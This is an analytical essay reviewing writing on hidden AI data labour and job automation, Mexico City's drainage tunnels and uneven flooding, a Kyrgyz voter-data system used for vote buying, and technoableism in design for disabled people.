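AI systems also need people to label examples and grade answers. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025) drew on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and recorded more than sixty cases of serious harm to mental health. A union and a labour-rights group are likely to hear from people with grievances, so neither sample can show how common these conditions are. Some of this work is now well paid. The recruitment firm Mercor said in 2025 that the experts it supplies to AI companies, including doctors and lawyers, earned more than $85 an hour on average.

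Call centres are a better test because their work could either move or disappear. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Moving jobs to cheaper countries would not by itself have reduced the world total. But the Philippine industry association says its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (November 2026), so some of the work was probably still moving. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Taylor's account explains the lower pay better than the missing jobs.

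### What machines do without help

The claim that machines only look clever because hidden people do the work is no longer true of AI. Taylor allowed for this in 2018, writing that talk of robots taking jobs gives technology agency that "it doesn't (yet?) possess". In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1991, and the proof passed a computer check. Hidden workers could not have supplied the proof, because no one knew it. AI agents also often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

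Data workers' labour goes into a model before anyone uses it, much as a teacher's goes into a pupil before an exam. A pupil who passes has really passed, however badly the school paid the teacher. Data workers should be paid properly for their labour, but it is a poor reason to doubt what the finished system can do.

Taylor's scepticism holds up better for particular products than for the technology in general. Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* describes a shopper who sees a chat window open and cannot tell whether the helper is a machine or a person pretending to be one. That doubt is still reasonable, since buyers rarely see a company's automation rate. Even very good systems leave work for people. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's changes to the code. That was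 the best result in the company's comparison. People still have to work out which changes are acceptable, though that work is skilled and not hidden. Physical robots lag further behind. Riek and Irani mention a robot that a Japanese nursing home bought to lift patients. Residents found it uncomfortable, staff preferred to use their hands, and within days it was in a closet.

### The threat of replacement

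Taylor's claim about discipline doesn't depend on how good the machines are. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, modelled the effect of the threat of automation on pay in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019). In their model, an employer who could automate a job has a better alternative if pay talks fail, so the worker settles for less even when the employer never buys the robot. This offers a mechanism for Taylor's intuition, though not evidence from actual negotiations. The model also suggests that the threat grows stronger as the technology improves, because the employer is less likely to be bluffing.

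Riek took a prototype robot into a busy North American hospital to find out how it might help the staff. Although nobody had threatened her job, the first thing a nurse said to the team was "Oh, you're here to take my job away." Riek and Irani also cite research in which robots made workers anxious about their jobs even in sectors where automation didn't endanger those jobs.

In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred British moderators' jobs at risk, saying that automated systems already took down most of the material that broke its rules. It also planned to move some of the work to other European offices and to contractors. The moderators' union complained that the announcement came just before a vote on whether the company should recognise it. TikTok described the change as a reorganisation, and the timing doesn't prove a motive. Moderators were Taylor's best example of workers the algorithm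 had not replaced, but seven years later TikTok gave automation as part of its reason for cutting their jobs.

The prediction about fast food has held up less well. CNN reported in 2024 that kiosks at McDonald's and similar chains had led customers to order more, which created extra work in the kitchen. California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 in April 2024, well above what the strikers had asked for, and most of the workers kept their jobs and got a raise. Jeffrey Clemens and two co-authors estimated in 2025 that the increase reduced employment in the sector by 2.7 per cent, while Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy at Berkeley found no loss.

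Riek and Irani think that everyday arguments make automation seem inevitable, and so discourage workers and engineers from bargaining over it. One argument is that nobody wants the jobs. They accept this for clearing mines and toxic waste, but answer that many "dirty" or "dull" jobs are unpleasant because of how employers run them, and that care work can be a good job with enough time, pay and equipment. Another is that labour shortages make robots necessary, to which they reply that low pay often causes the shortages. They dispute the promise that AI will only assist people by citing the bank JP Morgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise, where staff worked closely with AI tools for a year and in doing so automated key parts of their own jobs. They also doubt that the new jobs will be better than the old ones, and use Cowan's history to dispute the promise of more leisure.

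The paper is persuasive on pay and control, but less so when it groups robots with AI software. A program that learns a perfumer's methods may well threaten the perfumer, while a lifting machine in a closet doesn't threaten a nurse. Riek and Irani cite a comparison of machine shops by the journalist Simon Head, which shows how much depends on who is in charge. At the Treuhand workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, skilled machinists decide how to use advanced tools to make a component, and strong unions protect that control. At Caterpillar and John Deere in the United States, engineers specify the process in detail and machinists carry it out, which leads to lower quality.

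Economists who expect real displacement have good evidence too. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Elsewhere they describe "so-so technologies", which replace workers without raising productivity much. That is a fair description of Taylor's kiosk, and it means a disappointing machine can still put somebody out of work. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. But the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours.

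Companies still blame relatively few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The count could be too high, because blaming AI looks better to investors than blaming falling sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out people whom companies never hired, and those are the young workers in Brynjolfsson's study. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but a call-centre worker can't easily move into one of those jobs.

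American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so Taylor was right that the jobless future was not about to arrive. But her demands make more sense if the machines work without hidden operators, since workers would gain little from owning robots that each needed one.

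## Harm out of sight: Mexico City's drains, a voter database and technology for disabled people

Customers overlook the workers behind fauxtomation because they see only a machine. In Mexico City, keeping richer residents' streets dry harms people whom those residents overlook, mostly because those people live far away. *Engineers Don't Solve Problems* (Chahim, 2018) traces how this came about. Chahim, a former environmental engineer, was studying the city's water crisis for a doctorate in anthropology. He borrows Rob Nixon's term "slow violence" for harm that is gradual, dispersed and therefore easily overlooked.

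### How the city sank

Mexico City stands on old lakebeds in a valley that no natural river drains. The Grand Canal, which opened in 1900, used gravity to carry the city's rain and sewage more than thirty miles north to farms in the Mezquital valley. At about the same time, the growing city began to draw groundwater with mechanical pumps. The lakebed clay shrinks permanently when it loses water, so the ground began to sink.

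The canal could not tolerate much sinking. Conagua's *Acciones de infraestructura de drenaje y abastecimiento de agua en el Valle* (2012), a report by the national water commission, puts its 1910 slope at 19 centimetres per kilometre. That is a drop of about nine metres over the whole length, and parts of the city centre sank by roughly as much during the twentieth century. By 2007 the canal's capacity had fallen from 80 cubic metres a second to 15, and engineers had to install more pumps along a route that had once run downhill.

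Heavy rain on 15 July 1951 flooded half the city with sewage and paralysed it for ten days. Officials blamed clogged drains, although Nabor Carrillo and other scientists had shown in the 1940s that pumping groundwater was making the city sink. Engineers then moved wells out of the centre, mainly to the south and east, where poor migrants from the countryside were settling. They also designed a system of deep tunnels in firmer ground, and its first stage opened in 1975. The main tunnel, the Central Emitter, was wide enough for President Luis Echeverría to tour with a convoy of trucks. The government took out full-page newspaper advertisements declaring that the war on flooding had been won.

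The centre has not had a flood on the scale of 1951 since. But when the wells moved to the outskirts, the ground there began to sink, and sewers built to run downhill tilted or broke. They now overflow after modest rain, and people wade through the sewage on their way to work. The water table there is falling too. Chahim writes that more than a million poor residents received water a few times a week at most, and that women had to stay at home waiting for tanker trucks that might never come. Because each flood is small and local, it looks like an isolated accident and causes far less anger than the 1951 flood, which brought rowing boats into the city centre.

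He also argues that the tunnels encouraged the city to keep growing. Conagua largely agrees. It admitted in 2012 that water imported from other valleys to replace overpumped groundwater had gone to new developments instead. It added that no amount of infrastructure would be enough without proper urban planning.

He is less convincing when he says that the tunnels drain the aquifer. They carry off rain and sewage, and the aquifer is drained by wells. Greene Castillo (2023) explains in *Poblamiento, territorio y agua en el Valle de México* that much of the old lakebed hardly lets water through. Rain that stayed there would mostly have flooded the streets. His argument is stronger for rain that falls on the hillsides. According to *Condiciones hídricas en la cuenca del Valle de México* (2019), the valley takes 639 million cubic metres a year more from its aquifers than they can replace, while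 521 million cubic metres of surface run-off leave for the Tula basin to the north. The city could never catch all of that run-off, but its volume is not far short of the aquifers' deficit.

### Which floodgates to close

In a heavy storm the tunnels fill up. Engineers then have to close some of the gates between the tunnels and the surface sewers, or the tunnels will overflow in places nobody can control. The water held back by a closed gate comes up in the street.

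Suppose two districts each send 20 cubic metres of water a second towards a tunnel that can carry only 20. If the engineers shut one district's gate for half an hour, 36,000 cubic metres stay there, enough to cover 36 hectares to a depth of ten centimetres. Shutting either gate holds back the same volume, so somebody has to decide which district to flood. Chahim calls it an open secret that engineers are not allowed to flood the central neighbourhoods where the rich and powerful live. They generally close the gates in poorer districts on the outskirts, often where their own families live.

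Official records confirm that engineers make such choices, but not that they always spare the rich. During a storm on 6 September 2009, operators could not open the gates on the river Tlalnepantla more than 35 centimetres without flooding built-up areas downstream. That left too much water in the Western Emitter, a tunnel that burst and flooded the middle-class suburb of Valle Dorado. Engineers at the national university estimated that a storm of that size comes once in 30 to 90 years. Conagua put the chance of at least one such storm in the tunnel's 46 years at 40 to 79 per cent.

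The claim about rich and poor rests mainly on what engineers told Chahim. He repeats it in a later essay, *Self-devouring Urbanism*, published by Items. There he reports that the government was building a railway terminal in the reservoir of the Ruiz Cortines dam, so engineers had to send the floodwater elsewhere and were told to avoid wealthy areas along the way. Greene Castillo found that better-off families live mostly in the west and centre and poorer ones in the east and north, which is consistent with the claim. Comparing a log of gate closures with a map of incomes would provide much stronger evidence.

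The later essay also describes a flood whose cause is easier to see. Ejidal San Isidro is a poor neighbourhood below the El Ángulo dam, on the north-western edge of the metropolis. The local government allowed developers to build warehouses partly inside the reservoir, and companies such as Amazon and FedEx now use them. By most estimates, the reservoir lost two-thirds of its surface and at least half its volume. One night the dam's operator opened the spillway with little warning, and sewage and floodwater ran through dozens of homes. Officials said the residents had invaded the land below the dam. A resident pointed at the warehouses and asked, "Now you tell me, who is invading who?" The case is a concrete example of the editorial's claim that one group's success is another's failure, because the people harmed can be identified and the decision that harmed them is on record.

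### Four swimming pools a minute

Chahim writes that the tunnels expel an average of four Olympic swimming pools of water a minute. An Olympic pool holds about 2,500 cubic metres, so this is about 167 cubic metres a second. Greene Castillo puts the flow out of the valley through the whole drainage system at 50.9 cubic metres a second, or about 1.2 pools a minute.

The higher figure is almost exactly the system's maximum capacity in 2007, which Conagua put at 165 cubic metres a second. The capacity had been 280 in 1975, when the metropolis had about half as many people. Chahim probably mistook a maximum for an average. The mistake overstates the ordinary flow more than threefold, but it does little to weaken his argument about floods, which depends on how much the system can carry in a storm.

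### Solving problems or moving them

Chahim argues that engineering "transforms" problems rather than solving them, creating new ones for other people and later generations. Conagua's work in Chalco, on the eastern edge of the metropolis, is a good example. The ground beside the Compañía canal there has sunk by up to 40 centimetres a year, and crews kept adding soil to the embankments to stop the canal overflowing. The extra weight made the embankments sink and crack faster, and some eventually stood more than ten metres high. They broke several times between 2000 and 2011, before engineers replaced the worst stretch with a tunnel and a pumping station.

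The thesis is too easy to defend as a universal law, because every intervention has some side effect. The important questions are how large the new problem is compared with the old one and who has to live with it. Chahim concedes that some interventions are better than others and that new technologies will be crucial for addressing environmental problems. He wants the public, not only politicians and engineers, to decide which problems it can accept.

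The Atotonilco treatment plant shows why the concession matters. Chahim describes farmers in the Mezquital valley irrigating crops with a mix of rain, excrement and industrial waste, but he does not mention the plant, which began operating in 2016. Greene Castillo reports that it treats more than 60 per cent of the Valley of Mexico's wastewater and benefits about 300,000 people in the Mezquital. The plant does not refill Mexico City's aquifer, but it has reduced an existing harm without obviously causing an equal one to other people.

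The same reply applies to his doubts about electric cars. He once asked a Tesla executive whether cheap, efficient cars would lead people to drive more and cause new problems where companies mine lithium. The executive replied that "those are questions for philosophers". He should have been given an answer, since people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper. But the extra driving would have to be enormous to cancel the whole benefit.

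### The new tunnel and the airport

From 1992 to 2007, engineers could not shut the Central Emitter for maintenance, because the sinking city had no other way to get rid of its sewage. According to Conagua, a failure of the tunnel could have flooded more than 217 square kilometres, with over five metres of water at the airport. In 2008 the government therefore began building a parallel tunnel, the Eastern Emitter. It is about 62 kilometres long and can carry 150 cubic metres a second, according to Mexico's federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador opened it in December 2019, and Conagua promised in *Túnel Emisor Oriente, majestuosa obra que representa continuidad y cambio* (2019) that it would reduce the risk of floods, mainly in the east.

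Chahim had predicted that the tunnel would prevent catastrophes at first but be too small within a couple of decades. The first part seems right, although the main evidence comes from someone with an interest in saying so. After 100 millimetres of rain fell in one day in the south of the city, the head of Conagua told the newspaper Milenio that the tunnel had prevented worse floods. It is too early to judge the second part, but the planners left little room for error. They calculated that the valley needed a drainage capacity of 315 cubic metres a second, which is exactly its 2007 capacity plus that of the new tunnel.

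The tunnel also moved harm outside the valley. In September 2021 the river Tula flooded the town of Tula, in the state of Hidalgo, and more than a dozen patients died after a hospital lost power. Milenio reported that, according to Conagua's representative in Hidalgo, water from the Eastern Emitter had increased the river's flow there by 20 per cent. Rain had already filled the river, and by that figure the tunnel supplied about a sixth of the water. Still, the danger was foreseeable, since in 2012 Conagua had listed work on the Tula's channel among the projects that governments had yet to agree on.

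In and around Mexico City, the tunnel has helped less than Chahim expected. He thought it would make floods like the one in Chalco in 2000 less likely, but in August 2024 sewage filled streets and homes there again and stayed for about a month. A large tunnel does little for a district whose own sewers have sunk or clogged. In August 2025 record rain flooded the capital's main square and stopped flights at the airport for several hours. That fits his observation that floods were reaching places the engineers could once protect.

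Chahim expected the new airport at Texcoco to attract so much building that the run-off would overwhelm the tunnel. In October 2018, less than three months after the essay appeared, President-elect López Obrador held a public consultation in which about 70 per cent of voters preferred to convert an air base elsewhere. He then cancelled the partly built airport, so the forecast will never be tested. The consultation was a public decision about engineering, which Chahim had asked for, but not a very good one. Only about a million people took part, little more than 1 per cent of the electorate, and the team that organised the vote worked for López Obrador, who had campaigned against the airport.

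### A register that helped campaigners buy votes

While the harm in Mexico City was a side effect, somebody in Kyrgyzstan seems to have misused voters' data on purpose, and the public found out only because a hacker broke in. *Data Against Democracy* (Zhumakadyr kyzy, 2018) describes Samara, an online voter-management system that served the campaign of Sooronbay Jeenbekov, the ruling elite's candidate in the presidential election of 15 October 2017. Its name came from the website samara.kg, which had belonged to an estate agency. According to the article, the server held passport numbers, tax numbers and biometric data for about two million people, in a country of six million.

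Buying votes in Kyrgyzstan used to be unreliable. Campaigners went door to door with cash, but some of the people who took it were not registered, and others sold the same vote several times. Since 2015, citizens have had to submit biometric data before they can vote. Samara contained a copy of this data, so campaigners could check that a seller was eligible and later see whether they had voted. The government had introduced biometric registration to prevent fraud, and it did make some kinds harder. But it also made vote buying more reliable, which is close to what Chahim means by transforming a problem.

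The day before the election a hacker called suppermario12 released a video from inside the system. *Elections in Kyrgyzstan 2017*, a forensic report by the Swedish digital-security organisation Qurium, includes a transcript. "Curators" were responsible for groups of voters in places such as universities and hospitals. The system marked each voter as "kissed" or "not kissed", where "kissed" meant bribed or threatened. According to the video, teachers, doctors and students risked losing their jobs or university places if they failed to vote for Jeenbekov.

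Qurium and the Kyrgyz news site Kloop tried to find out where samara.kg had been hosted. Several services archive the records that link web addresses to servers. These archives showed that samara.kg moved on 13 September 2017 to a server address shared with dozens of government sites, including ones for biometric registration, and stayed there until the hacker took control of it. Google had saved a copy of its login page, and Qurium could recreate the page's appearance with design files from a government site. A second website, mls.kg, moved to the same address on the eve of the vote and showed an identical login page on election day, so the hack may not have disabled the system.

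The authorities denied that samara.kg had ever run on a government server, which these records make hard to believe. But the records don't show what was behind the login page. The evidence for that comes from the video and from several Jeenbekov campaigners, who told Kloop that they had used the site to register and control votes. Qurium concluded only that such a system "might exist" and called for a deeper investigation, whereas Zhumakadyr kyzy treats the system's contents and purpose as established.

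Samara's effect on the result is much less certain. Jeenbekov won 54 per cent of the vote and needed more than half to avoid a second round. About 1.7 million people voted, so his margin above half was nearly 70,000 votes. Campaigners could have bribed or frightened that many people, but neither account shows how many votes they gained through Samara, or how many they would have gained with cash and a paper list. The ballot was also secret. Samara could record that somebody had voted, but it is unclear how it could have revealed their choice. Frightened voters may still have believed it could.

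The security services questioned Rinat Tuhvatshin, Kloop's executive director, for three hours about the investigation. He told Zhumakadyr kyzy that a future president might use Samara against the previous leaders. Jeenbekov resigned in October 2020 after protests over a later election, for parliament, in which vote-buying was widespread. In 2024 a court in Bishkek ordered the foundation behind Kloop to close.

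### Technology for disabled people

Ashley Shew's contribution to Logic is about how technology fails disabled bodies. Shew is a philosopher of technology at Virginia Tech who became an amputee in 2014 and is hard of hearing. Her title, "Different Ways of Moving Through the World", implies that walking on two legs is only one way of getting about. In *Transmobility*, Nelson, Shew and Stevens (2019) develop the idea with sketches and stories of their own bodies using crutches, walkers, prosthetic limbs and wheelchairs.

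In a 2019 essay for Nursing Clio, Shew uses the example of the bebionic, a prosthetic arm that comes in a version for women. She welcomes this version because manufacturers usually design for men and then adapt the result badly. She objects to reports that such an arm lets people "overcome" their bodies. She sees it as a tool for mundane tasks, and many people who have lost one arm manage without a prosthesis because it is awkward and does too little. Some wear one mainly to make other people comfortable. Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau reviewed 25 years of research in 2007 and found that about a quarter of adults rejected their arm prostheses. This supports Shew, although most adults did not reject theirs.

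Shew thinks this happens because designers listen to the wrong people. An engineer with two arms may assume the aim is to replace a missing arm, while an amputee may care more about how much a prosthesis weighs, or just want a better jar opener. Shew told Science Friday that many teams win praise for humanitarian work without ever talking to the disabled people who might use their devices. She also complained in Amplitude's *The Pros and Cons of Whiz-Bang Amputee Technology* (2023) that many people in technology see disabled people as "test pilots".

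She coined "technoableism" for the attitude behind this. Kinross's *What needs fixing?* gives the definition from Shew's 2023 book *Against Technoableism*: faith in what technology can do, combined with the belief that eliminating disability is desirable. People with this attitude praise a machine that makes a wheelchair user walk and forget that they could have made the entrance accessible instead. Shew's *Ableism, Technoableism, and Future AI* (2020) applied the idea to assumptions about who will benefit from AI. Her *How To Get A Story Wrong* (2022) added that stereotypes about disabled life affect how companies design and market their products. She then edited the Petrie-Flom Center symposium *Addressing Technoableism* (2023). Most of its writers were disabled, and it called for less deference to outside experts. Earle and Shew's *Cyborg-technology relations* (2024) asked philosophers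 of technology to consider disabled users too.

The argument about knowledge is the stronger of the two. People who use a device all day learn things about it that its designers can't, and asking them takes little effort. The argument against eliminating disability is harder to apply, because disabled people disagree about it. Someone losing their sight to a treatable disease, for example, will probably want the treatment. Shew partly allows for this by distinguishing technology that pushes people towards nondisabled standards from technology that frees them to live as they choose, but the same device can do both.

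The issue's print edition includes a photograph of Bill Clinton with Dean Kamen, whose iBOT wheelchair could climb stairs and raise its user to the eye level of a standing person. Some users loved the iBOT and campaigned to bring it back after Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2009, even though it sounds like technoableism, since it adapts the user to the stairs without changing the stairs. It had cost about $25,000, and American public insurance would not pay most of that.
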